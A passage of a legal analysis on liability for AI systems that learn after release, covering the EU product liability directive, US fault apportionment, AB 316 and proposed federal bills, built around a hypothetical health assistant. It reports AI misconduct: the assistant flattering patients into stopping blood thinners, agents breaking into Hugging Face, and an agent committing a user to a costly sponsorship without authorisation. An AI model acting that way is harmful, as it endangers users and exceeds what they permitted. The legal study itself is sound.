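The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health, which could matter to people who say a chatbot reinforced their delusions. The directive also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work, and the loss of data that people don't use professionally. Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the old 500-euro deduction for property damage disappears.

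A patient who has a stroke can recover her medical costs and lost income. National law decides whether she also receives money for pain and suffering. The directive provides only compensation, not punitive damages like the $3 million the jury awarded K.G.M. But the developer cannot use its terms of service to limit its liability to her, and member states cannot cap that liability.

Purely financial losses, privacy breaches and discrimination are not enough for a claim by themselves. If the retailer's chatbot told a customer to bypass a heater's safety switch and her kitchen burned down, she could claim for the damage to the kitchen. The retailer could not claim for losing customers as a result, because only natural persons can sue.

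### Defectiveness when a product keeps learning

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. The court considers the expectations of the public at large. Under Article 7(2)(c), it must also take into account the effect of "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features" after release. According to recital 32, people may legitimately expect a manufacturer to design software and algorithms to prevent hazardous behaviour. A manufacturer that designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should therefore "remain liable for behaviour that causes harm".

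This weakens the defence that users taught the assistant something its developer never wanted, but it does not make every harmful answer a defect, because the ability to learn is only one of the circumstances the court weighs. Izquierdo Grau would apply the provision only to generative AI, which he equates with systems that keep learning. However, a generative model can have fixed weights, and a smart thermostat can learn without generating anything. The provision's words "any ability" cover both the assistant's weekly training and its memory.

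Nobody knows how rare dangerous advice must be for a system to be as safe as the public has a right to expect. Nguyen's criticism of the Australian test also applies to the European one, since Australia modelled its test on the 1985 directive. Izquierdo Grau describes two ways Spanish scholars would make the question more concrete. Atienza Navarro asks whether the system's ability to learn makes an activity substantially safer than if a person performed it. Herbosa Martínez and Navas Navarro ask whether the manufacturer could have avoided the behaviour by adopting a reasonable alternative, a test similar to the one in section 2(b) of the American Third Restatement.

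Suppose pharmacists answering similar questions by telephone wrongly endorsed stopping a drug 40 times in 10,000. The eighth version makes this mistake 8 times in 10,000, so it would probably pass Atienza Navarro's test. It would fail the second test, because the developer could have prevented five of the six added injuries for $300,000 a month. The second test suits a system that has deteriorated better, since an assistant could become four times worse and still be safer than the pharmacists.

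A warning to clinics would help the developer less than in the United States. Warnings are part of how a manufacturer presents a product, but under recital 31 they cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The patient could also rely on the developer's decision to restore the release version in August. Article 7 lists recalls and other safety measures among the circumstances a court considers, whereas the American rule on later repairs mostly keeps evidence of them from the jury. Restoring the release version does not create a presumption of a defect, and a product is not defective merely because a better version exists.

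### Defects that arise after release

A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it placed the product on the market. Without an exception to this rule, the health assistant's developer would have a strong defence, because the release version endorsed stopping a drug only a quarter as often as the eighth version did.

Article 11(2) removes the defence if the defect is due to software, including updates and upgrades, or to a substantial modification, as long as this is within the manufacturer's control. It also removes the defence if the manufacturer failed to supply an update necessary for safety. Changes that someone else makes with the manufacturer's consent count as within its control. Recital 50 names machine-learning algorithms as one source of later defects for which manufacturers remain liable.

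The exception covers most learning from users, though it applies to the five ways of learning for different reasons.

| Way of learning | What changes after release | Is it within the developer's control? |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled ratings | The developer trains and releases a new version | Yes, because the developer supplies the update |
| Frequent retraining on live interactions | The same, sometimes several times a day | Yes, even if nobody reviews a particular release |
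| Memory kept for one user | The stored notes, but not the model | Probably, because the developer's software selects and uses the notes |
| Adaptation within one conversation | Nothing that lasts | The defence hardly arises, because a patient could have talked the same version into the same answer on its first day |
| A customer's own fine-tuning | The customer's copy of the model | Yes if the developer offers or authorises it, but probably not if the customer downloaded an open model and trained it independently |

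For the first two methods, it makes no difference that users supplied the ratings, because the updates are the developer's.

The developer's liability is less certain when the harmful behaviour comes from memory. The developer could argue that the patient supplied the notes, that the clinic turned the feature on, and that notes are information rather than software. But the notes have no effect until the developer's software retrieves them and gives them to the model. If that combination produces dangerous advice, the defect is in software that the developer runs, and the developer also provided the setting that the clinic turned on.

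Article 11(2) seems to require a manufacturer to have control over whatever made the product defective. Without that limit, the definition of control could cover too much in fine-tuning cases, because it includes the ability to supply updates, and almost any developer can publish a new version of its model. On that reading, Moonshot would not be liable for a defect that Cursor's training had introduced just because Moonshot can release another version of Kimi. Recital 18 supports this reading, since it says a manufacturer does not consent to a connection with other software merely by making it technically possible.

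### Systems released before December 2026

Many chatbots were already on the market, and their developers may argue that the 1985 rules still apply. The outcome could depend on whether later learning is a substantial modification. Under Recital 39, a substantially modified product counts as new once someone supplies it again. Under Recital 40, an AI system's continuous learning can also cause such a modification, and the new product then counts as reaching the market when the change occurs.

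A fourfold rise in dangerous advice raises the level of risk. But if no safety rule sets its own threshold, the change in performance must also not have been foreseen in the initial risk assessment. So a developer that had written in 2026 that ratings might make its assistant too agreeable could cite that to argue that its product was still the old one, while a developer that had never considered the problem would face the new rules. A court could avoid this odd result by treating each newly trained version as a separate product.

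The same question affects the ten-year limit on claims, which starts again after a substantial modification. Izquierdo Grau thinks a fixed limit is an awkward fit for products that keep changing, but he accepts that ten years may be enough because technology becomes obsolete quickly. The limit will rarely matter for an assistant that changes every week.

### The state-of-the-art defence

The developer can also avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Recital 52 refers to the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the developer knew, throughout the period in which the product was within its control. The article itself refers to the time of release "or" that period, so a developer might argue that only knowledge at the time of release counts.

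Neither date would help the health assistant's developer. OpenAI had published its accounts of GPT-4o two years before the assistant's launch, and the engineer's test of 5,000 conversations required no new scientific knowledge. It does not matter that the developer had received no complaints when the first patient was injured. The defence might protect a developer whose model had learned harmful behaviour that no existing test could reveal.

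States can keep or introduce exceptions to this defence, subject to conditions. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) lists nine states that have kept the defence in their laws or bills, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Finland's bill leaves it out.

### Disclosure and the presumptions

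The patient has to prove the defect, her injury and the causal link between them. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, Article 9 requires the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court must also consider trade secrets and can protect them.

An American plaintiff can already demand such documents, but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes the duty as a significant change in countries where parties have had little access to each other's evidence. The patient could ask for the engineer's test results, the version history and the ratings. Under Recital 42, the duty also covers documents that the developer must create by compiling or classifying evidence it has. It probably does not cover retraining the assistant without the ratings, because that would produce new evidence. Freeman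 and colleagues report that Denmark's bill expressly lets courts order newly compiled documents, while Finland's does not require a party to create new material.

If the developer fails to disclose the evidence it should, the court presumes that the product was defective. A developer that deleted the eighth version before the lawsuit could reply that the version is no longer at its disposal. The patient would then have a stronger case if EU or national law had required the product to keep logs, because the court also presumes a defect when a product breaches a mandatory safety requirement.

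She could use other presumptions as well, all of which the developer may rebut:

- **Obvious malfunction.** The court presumes a defect if one caused the damage during foreseeable use. The directive's example is an exploding glass bottle. An answer that tells a patient to stop a blood thinner without speaking to anyone might qualify, though the developer would say that a fluent, polite answer is nothing like an explosion.
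- **Typical damage.** Once she has proved a defect, the court presumes causation if her injury is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
- **Excessive difficulty.** If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, because of technical complexity for example, she need only show that a defect or causal link is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI works.

The last presumption is less useful if the developer has kept the patient's conversation and every version of the system. An expert could then rerun the conversation on each version, which may be expensive but not necessarily excessively difficult. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language for this threshold, and that courts may have to decide whether the directive permits it.

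The presumption about typical damage could change the result for patients injured early on. If the overall rates were the only evidence, a patient injured after the fourth update would narrowly lose in an American court, because the chance that the updates caused her injury is exactly 50%. A European court could presume causation for a patient who had a stroke after stopping her blood thinner on the assistant's advice, if it found that version of the assistant defective. The 50% chance would probably not be enough to rebut the presumption, but a rerun could rebut it by showing that the release version would have given the same patient the same answer.

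Without the presumptions, she could be worse off than in the United States. According to recital 48, national courts in Europe often require a high degree of probability, so even the 75% chance after the eighth update might not be enough.

### The three patients under European law

The claims of the three patients who had strokes depended heavily on what the developer knew under American law, but the developer's knowledge and care are irrelevant under the directive, apart from the objective test in the state-of-the-art defence.

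| Patient injured in | Claim about the developer's conduct in the US | Claim under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Week 3 | Weak, because nobody had yet reported a problem | Good if 3.4 endorsements in 10,000 is too many, since the developer could have discovered the rise |
| Week 6 | Strong, because managers had the test results | Stronger on defectiveness, with the rate at 5.7 |
| Week 9 | Strongest, because managers left a version they distrusted running | Strongest on defectiveness, with the rate at 8.0 |

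The patient from week 3 gains most, because she has to show that the third version was less safe than the public had a right to expect, not that a careful developer would have run the engineer's test by 24 June. The patient from week 9 gains less, but she can still sue over the managers' delay under national negligence law.

### Which countries are ready

A directive takes effect through national legislation. In August 2026, Reed Smith counted three member states that had completed theirs: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve more had draft laws, and the firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. The German parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) announced that week that the law had passed.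 The German rules apply from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*).

Austria was further behind. Consultation on its draft ended on 12 November and, according to Januschewsky, the government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. Other states may have finished during the autumn, so the August count is a minimum.

A patient in a country that misses the deadline cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. Courts there must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and she might have a claim against the state for its delay.

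### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second directive, on claims that depend on fault. It would have kept each country's negligence law but made fault and causation easier to prove. Courts could have ordered providers and professional users of high-risk AI to disclose evidence, even before a lawsuit, and presumed that they had breached their duty of care if they refused. Courts could also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output, if the claimant proved the fault, that it was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and that the output had caused the damage. For AI that was not high-risk, this presumption of causation would have applied only if the link between the fault and the output was excessively difficult to prove.

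The proposal would have mattered most for claims outside the product rules. A patient could have used it against a clinic that carelessly told the assistant to support whatever patients decided about their medicines. It could also have helped companies, as well as people who suffered discrimination or financial loss, where national law allowed their claims. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

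Members of the European Parliament argued on 22 October 2026 about reviving the withdrawn AI liability directive. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, for which people would hold the manufacturer liable. She wanted a liability law that also covered testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that Europe needed less regulation and already had a full rulebook in the AI Act.

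The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had taken a similar position earlier that month, insisting that the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). The division partly crosses party lines. In Jahangir's interview, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, named the centre-right MEP Axel Voss among those who see gaps in the law.

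Kokalari's answer is incomplete, because the AI Act does not compensate injured people. But van Sparrentak's comparison with chargers is a better argument for Directive 2024/2853 than for the withdrawn AI Liability Directive, which would still have required proof of fault. The product liability rules already adopted will treat AI developers much like charger makers when their systems injure someone.

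She is right that the law leaves a gap around testing. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. A company in Hugging Face's position could not claim under the product rules, because only natural persons can. The rules also might not cover a model that its developer is still testing outside the EU, because it may never have reached the European market. Reviving the 2022 text might have helped such a company prove negligence, but it would not have made the developer strictly liable.

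## Dividing responsibility among developers, deployers and users

A developer that faces liability will usually try to share it with the clinic, the injured patient or the users whose ratings shaped the system. American courts have few precedents for dividing liability this way. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. She quotes Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, who considers it unsettled whether users share legal responsibility for what they instruct models to do. The liability of users who only rated answers has been explored even less.

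### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that nobody may be responsible for what a learning machine does. In Matthias's view, we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they know what it will do and can choose between courses of action. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes this control to the operator through the manual, and the operator accepts responsibility by using the machine as the manual describes. A machine that learns in use has no such manual. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses a meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory.

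The usual reply is that the manufacturer did control whether to sell a lift that learns. The health assistant's developer likewise chose what the assistant would learn from, how often to retrain it and whether to keep it running. Matthias accepts in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without advertising their dangers, though he adds that there may be no safer alternative. That may be true of sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor tower, but the health assistant's release version worked without weekly training on ratings.

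Matthias also gives too little weight to statistics. He acknowledges that a maker may be able to predict how often a machine will fail, but dismisses this because it doesn't guarantee what the machine will do on a particular occasion. Product law has never required makers to predict individual failures, even makers of bottles. The health assistant's developer can't tell which patient will receive the bad advice, but it can measure how often the assistant gives it and reduce that rate.

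The choice to release a learning system therefore justifies holding the developer responsible for dangers it could have anticipated, including the system learning to give bad advice that patients like. This choice is a weaker basis for blame if the system learns something nobody could have anticipated or tested for. A court might still impose strict liability, but it would be deciding who should pay for an accident rather than finding fault. The developer's choice also doesn't settle how to divide responsibility, since the clinic chose to adopt the assistant and the patient chose to use it.

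Tigard (2021) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology has not created a responsibility gap, because moral responsibility is a flexible process. Kiener (2024) argues in *AI and Responsibility* that the real difficulty is that too many people are responsible. On Kiener's account, someone must answer for a harm if they contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if they took every care. A lorry driver who blamelessly hits a child still owes the family an explanation. When an AI system causes harm, engineers, testers, regulators and users may all owe an explanation. Nobody can call all of them to account, and picking out a few would be arbitrary.

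Kiener distinguishes this moral duty to answer from legal liability, but one premise of the argument has a close legal parallel. The premise is that if two people each do enough to cause a death, both are fully responsible for it, and adding a third person does not reduce their responsibility. Under joint and several liability, each defendant can be made to pay the full damages, whereas under several liability each pays only a share.

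### The legal tools

Courts limit negligence to harm of a kind that a reasonable person could have foreseen, but the defendant need not have foreseen the exact sequence of events. For the health assistant, it is enough that a reasonable developer could have foreseen that training on ratings might teach it to endorse dangerous medical decisions, even if no one imagined a particular patient, a blood thinner and a stroke.

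A defendant can also point to an intervening cause, an act by someone else between the defendant's conduct and the injury. The act ends the defendant's liability if it was extraordinary enough. Users' ratings are weak support for this defence because users gave them before the developer trained and released the update. The clinic's settings and the patient's decision to stop her drug may come later, but both are foreseeable responses to a health assistant.

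Misuse means using a product in a way its maker did not intend. It can defeat a claim if it was unforeseeable, but foreseeable misuse usually only reduces the damages. A chair maker, for example, can foresee that people will stand on its chairs, so it has to consider what happens when they do.

Under comparative fault, the jury assigns each party a percentage of the blame. California's supreme court extended this approach to strict product liability in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), so a patient's carelessness can reduce her damages even if she does not have to prove that the developer was careless. Many states award her nothing if her share of the blame reaches 50%, or in some states only if it exceeds 50%. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia still generally bar a negligence claim by anyone who was even slightly at fault.

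### Four kinds of user

**Honest raters** contributed to the harm without doing anything wrong. A patient who clicked thumbs-up was only saying she liked an answer and, like a clinician who rates answers, could not know how the developer would use the rating. Kiener assumes that everyone involved in developing and using AI has a general duty to guard against its usual risks. That is reasonable for someone behind the wheel of a self-driving car, but applying it to someone who rates a chatbot's reply stretches the idea of a duty.

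Suing the raters would be pointless anyway, because if 100,000 of them shared the cost of one $200,000 injury equally, each would owe $2. The greater danger is that a jury assigns them part of the fault even though they are not in the lawsuit, which many states allow. Under several liability, the patient cannot collect the raters' share from anyone else. If the jury moved 20 percentage points of the fault from the developer to "the users", she would lose $40,000. A court should not allow this unless the developer can show what the raters did wrong.

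**People who corrupt feedback on purpose** are at fault, but this seldom relieves the developer of responsibility. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after a group of users deliberately got it to post racist and abusive messages. Microsoft apologised, blamed a coordinated attack and accepted responsibility for not foreseeing it. A developer that trains on public feedback in 2026 can hardly argue that such an attack is extraordinary, as a company in Microsoft's position might have done in 2016.

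Kretschmer and colleagues would divide this risk by how a system is updated. If a system is released once and someone deceives it, they would hold the deployer liable, as when a driver enters a car park by showing its camera a fake number plate. If the system keeps learning from data that users can manipulate, they would make the developer and deployer jointly liable, because solving the problem may require both. Joint liability makes sense if the deployer collects the feedback or can screen it. But a clinic with no access to the pooled ratings can do nothing about false ones, and the developer should bear that loss.

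Responsibility is harder to divide when the injured user shaped the assistant's behaviour herself. Suppose a patient complains about her pills for weeks and tells the assistant to stop lecturing her. The assistant records in its memory that she prefers encouragement, and later encourages her to stop taking the pills.

Rerunning the user's conversation with memory on and off could show that her history contributed to the answer, but not that she was at fault. Complaining about side effects is an ordinary use of a health assistant, and the developer designed the memory that turned her complaints into advice. Her share of the blame should be small or zero. It would be larger if she had been clearly warned about the possible consequences and still told the assistant never to mention her doctor.

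**A bystander who never used the system** has the best claim to full compensation. Suppose a driver stops taking his epilepsy medicine on the assistant's advice, has a seizure at the wheel and hits a cyclist. The cyclist saw no warning, agreed to no terms and taught the assistant nothing. American product law generally protects bystanders as well as buyers, so the developer would mainly argue that the driver should not have been driving. A jury could put much of the blame on him, but the danger of driving after stopping such a medicine is foreseeable. Under several liability, the cyclist might still not be fully compensated if the driver had little money or insurance.

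### The misuse defence in Raine

In its November 2025 answer to the complaint in *Raine*, now part of the coordinated California proceeding, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam Raine's death and argued that his misuse of it had caused or contributed to any harm. It cited terms of use that required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safety measures. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times, and that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used it.

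The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT the way the company had programmed it to work. He said that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o to market and changed the model's instructions so that it would keep engaging with people who talked about self-harm. He also said the company had no explanation for what ChatGPT told Adam in his last hours. A jury may accept only part of either side's position.

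The terms of use help OpenAI less than they might seem to. A company that prohibits a use in its terms will find it difficult to argue that the use was unforeseeable. The terms could still support a reduction in damages, but a jury would ordinarily compare a 16-year-old's conduct with that of a reasonable person of his age and experience. The referrals are evidence that OpenAI took precautions, but also that the system detected the danger many times and continued the conversation.

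OpenAI's causation argument is separate and potentially stronger. If the user was already at serious risk, his family has to show that the product made a difference, whether or not he broke any rules.

The health assistant's developer would have a weaker misuse defence, since patients are supposed to ask the assistant about their medicines. A term of use against relying on its answers would contradict the product's purpose.

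### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, California Civil Code section 1714.46 (passed as AB 316) has prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule would apply to the health assistant's developer, a telehealth company that fine-tuned it and a clinic that used it.

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) found no example of a defendant winning by arguing that its AI system was responsible for its own actions. It did find that Air Canada had tried this argument, calling its chatbot a separate legal entity. The chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying to his grandmother's funeral. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument and ordered it to pay $812.02 in damages and fees.

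The industry group TechNet objected that the bill risked imposing strict liability by removing arguments about foreseeability and user error. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied in *AB 316* (2025) that the bill left the basis for liability unchanged. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) explained that plaintiffs would still have to prove every part of their claims. In September 2025 the Senate amended the bill to state explicitly that a defendant may still present any other affirmative defence, evidence about causation or foreseeability, and evidence that someone else was at fault.

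That amendment made the law narrower than some of its supporters may have expected. In May, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had cited an analysis describing the bill as an attempt to stop defendants from arguing that an AI had acted unforeseeably. The final text lets defendants present evidence about whether the AI's actions were foreseeable.

| The developer's argument | Can it make the argument under AB 316? |
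|---|---|
| The assistant changed by itself, so nobody is liable | No |
| We could not have foreseen that patients would reward this advice | Yes, but OpenAI's 2025 accounts make it hard to believe |
| The release version would have given the same answer | Yes, because this concerns causation |
| The clinic told the assistant to support whatever patients decided | Yes, because this concerns another party's fault |
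| Users taught it | Only as evidence about causation or about what particular users did wrong |

The last argument matters most for learning after release. AB 316 does not prohibit it, but a developer that blames users must now treat them as people whose conduct a jury can assess, and a jury would judge honest raters favourably.

### Control, authorisation and reliance

AB 316 does not specify how a jury should divide the blame. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a method for doing so in cases involving AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks. The court would read the record of the interaction to find where the system departed from what the user had authorised. It would then consider who controlled that step and who had relied on whom.

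One of Yao's examples is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed without his authorisation to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Yao would therefore look first to the companies that let the agent commit him without a spending limit or a request for confirmation. Heyneman would bear more responsibility if he had knowingly given the agent general authority to sign contracts.

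Reliance matters more when a person acts on the system's advice. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge sanctioned lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT invented. Yao would put most of the blame on the lawyers if the system had labelled the citations as unverified, but would consider the developer liable if it had presented them as real. A clinician using the health assistant is in a similar position to the lawyers, but a patient is not, because she lacks the training and the professional duty to check the advice.

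Yao borrows a rule from employment law for agents that drift away from their task altogether. An employer is not liable for an employee on a "frolic", meaning a substantial departure from the job for the employee's own purposes. Yao would likewise release the user from liability and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design. The analogy is awkward because the developer could claim that the agent's frolic released it too. AB 316 should prevent that argument in California.

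A clear and specific waiver could increase the user's share of responsibility in Yao's scheme, but general permission for the system to act on its own would not excuse every harmful act. Missing or selective records would count against whichever company controlled the logging.

Yao's method would work well for the patient who told her assistant to stop lecturing her, because the record would contain her instructions and any warnings. It would work less well for harm caused by pooled ratings, which do not appear in an injured patient's transcript. Without the developer's training records, a court might blame the patient's wording for something the developer had taught the assistant months earlier.

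### Dividing $200,000

Return to the patient who stopped her blood thinner on 5 August, in week 9, and suppose that she used the assistant through the clinic whose pharmacist had reported the same advice on 2 July. The clinic had kept offering the assistant to patients without telling them. The label on her pills told her not to stop taking them without speaking to her doctor, and she had read it. The jury sets her damages at $200,000 and divides the fault as follows:

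- **The developer, 60% ($120,000).** Its managers had known about the problem for almost four weeks and could have ended it in a day.
- **The clinic, 30% ($60,000).** It knew of one dangerous answer and could have switched the assistant off, but it had no access to the developer's test results.
- **The patient, 10% ($20,000).** She ignored the label, although she did so after a product sold for health advice had reassured her.

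No formula produces these figures, and another jury might reasonably choose 70, 20 and 10. If both companies can pay, the patient receives $180,000 whether liability is several or joint and several. The difference matters when one company cannot pay, for example because the clinic has closed and has no insurance.

| Rule | The patient recovers from the developer | The patient goes without |
|---|---|---|
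| Several liability | $120,000 | $80,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $180,000 | $20,000 |

Under several liability, the patient bears the clinic's $60,000 as well as her own $20,000. Under joint and several liability, the developer pays the clinic's share and gains a right to recover it from the clinic, though that right is worthless here. The argument for making the developer absorb the loss is that it was six times as much at fault as the patient and could have insured against a customer's failure. However, it would then pay 90% of the damages for 60% of the fault, which may lead developers to avoid small clinics.

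Some states use compromises. One divides the missing $60,000 between the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. The developer would pay six-sevenths of it, about $51,400, and the patient would recover roughly $171,400. California generally applies joint and several liability to economic losses such as medical bills, but only several liability to losses such as pain and suffering. If $120,000 of the patient's damages were economic and $80,000 were not, the developer would owe $108,000 for the first part and $48,000 for the second, or $156,000 in all. Texas makes a defendant jointly liable if its share of responsibility exceeds 50%, so this developer would owe the full $180,000. A developer found 50% responsible would ordinarily owe only $100,000.

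Contracts can change who finally pays. The developer might have required the clinic to reimburse it for any claim by the clinic's patients. If the clinic were solvent and a court enforced that promise in full, the developer could pay the patient $180,000 and recover all of it from the clinic, which would then bear the full amount despite having only 30% of the fault. The agreement would not reduce what the patient could claim, because she did not sign it. A term saying she used the assistant at her own risk would probably not help the developer much either. American courts generally do not let sellers disclaim liability for injuries that defective products cause to consumers, and in *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963) California's supreme court refused to enforce a hospital patient's waiver of negligence claims.

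Kretschmer and colleagues would stop developers from using contracts to pass on the duty to correct unlawful behaviour in systems that keep learning. They point out that the business dealing with the user may lack the knowledge and technical ability to fix the problem. That is a good reason to protect the clinic from paying for the developer's training decisions, but the clinic can read and change its own instructions, so there is little reason to stop it from accepting their cost.

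## Proposed liability regimes and how they treat learning after release

Two patients who receive the same bad advice from the health assistant may get different legal outcomes in different American states, largely because courts developed most of the rules for products that do not change. Several members of Congress, a nonprofit and some law professors want to change those rules or add to them. None of the federal proposals is law, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

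### The case for relying on existing law

The Trump administration thinks existing rules are good enough, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argue that they would work better than new ones. Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). President Trump has said the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand, Eastland reports. On 9 October his new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, but did not specify the consequences for failing to do so.

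The health assistant case gives this position some support, because the patient injured in week 9 already has a strong negligence claim and no new statute would improve her evidence much.

But Bessent described a broader rule than the one American courts apply, which requires the patient to prove a defect or carelessness. Neither report of the administration's position mentions systems that learn from users, so judges would still have to decide, state by state, whether a weekly update is a new product.

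Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston whom Stanciuc quotes, sees a different gap. He says AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. This gap matters less to the patient, since neither negligence nor product liability requires intent.

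Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called for new AI regulation at a hearing on 30 September, which put him at odds with the White House and much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, then introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. The bill would not cover a chatbot that gives bad advice about medicines.

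### The AI LEAD Act

Hawley had already sponsored a much wider bill with Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would create a federal product liability claim for harm that AI systems cause. An injured person could sue a developer for careless design, careless warnings or breaking an express promise about the product. They could also sue in strict liability if the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it. The bill treats every AI system as a product, so a court could no longer reject an Ohio patient's claim on the ground that software is intangible. It also covers financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress.

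The bill's definition of "design" bears most directly on learning. It includes the choice of training data, fine-tuning and the usual result of the intended development process, including "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product". The health assistant's developer can defeat a manufacturing defect claim by showing that the weekly training ran as planned. Under the bill, however, an unexpected result of that training would be part of the design, and the patient could challenge it directly.

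The bill is less helpful on timing. Courts would judge a defect at the time of "sale or distribution", but the bill does not specify whether an update counts as a new distribution. In a claim over inadequate warnings, the patient must prove what the developer knew or should have foreseen when the product left its control, but the assistant runs on the developer's own computers and so never leaves its control. A court could solve both problems by treating each update as a new distribution, but the bill does not require this.

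The bill also contains no separate duty to monitor, warn or repair after release. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary presents the absence of prescribed steps as a way to let companies keep innovating. A patient complaining about the managers' delay would have to describe it as careless design. This is possible because the definition of design also includes testing and auditing, but it is an awkward description of a decision not to roll back.

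The bill requires proof of a reasonable alternative design in a negligent design claim but does not repeat that requirement for strict liability. A patient might therefore win in strict liability without proposing a better way to train the assistant, though a court could decide that the omission was a drafting mistake. Even in a negligence claim, she would not have to prove an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill does not expressly define that term, as the law firm Leake Andersson notes in *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The bill also lets a court infer a defect from the kind of incident that occurred, much as the malfunction doctrine does.

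Arguing that users taught the system its harmful behaviour would be a poor defence for a developer. The bill does not hold a developer strictly liable for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification", which it defines as a deliberate change that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. A user's thumbs-up cannot meet that definition when the developer supplied the button and trained on the clicks. Users who corrupt the ratings on purpose can be liable themselves, because the bill's definition of a deployer includes anyone who uses a system for personal purposes, and a deployer that causes harm by intentionally misusing a system is liable as if it were the developer.

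Under the bill, if the developer is in the lawsuit and can pay, the court must dismiss the business that deployed the system unless that business substantially modified or intentionally misused the product. The court would probably dismiss the clinic from the federal case, even though it kept offering the assistant after its pharmacist reported the dangerous advice on 2 July. The patient could still sue the clinic for negligence under state law, since the bill displaces state law only where the two conflict. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the clinic may have to pay in the developer's place.

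The Senate sent the AI LEAD Act to its Judiciary Committee in September 2025, and it has not become law. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would also let people sue developers for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, the draft would override state frameworks for regulating AI, while the AI LEAD Act allows stronger state protections.

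### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *RISE Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate. The bill would make developers immune from civil liability for an AI system's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the system to serve a client. The professional would still have a duty to verify the system's answers, according to *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Sen. Cynthia Lummis, 2025).

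To qualify for this safe harbour, the developer must publish a model card and a model specification before release. The model card describes the training data, tests and limitations, and the model specification contains the instructions that set the system's intended behaviour. The developer must also keep both documents up to date and clearly tell professionals about known failures. The immunity does not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

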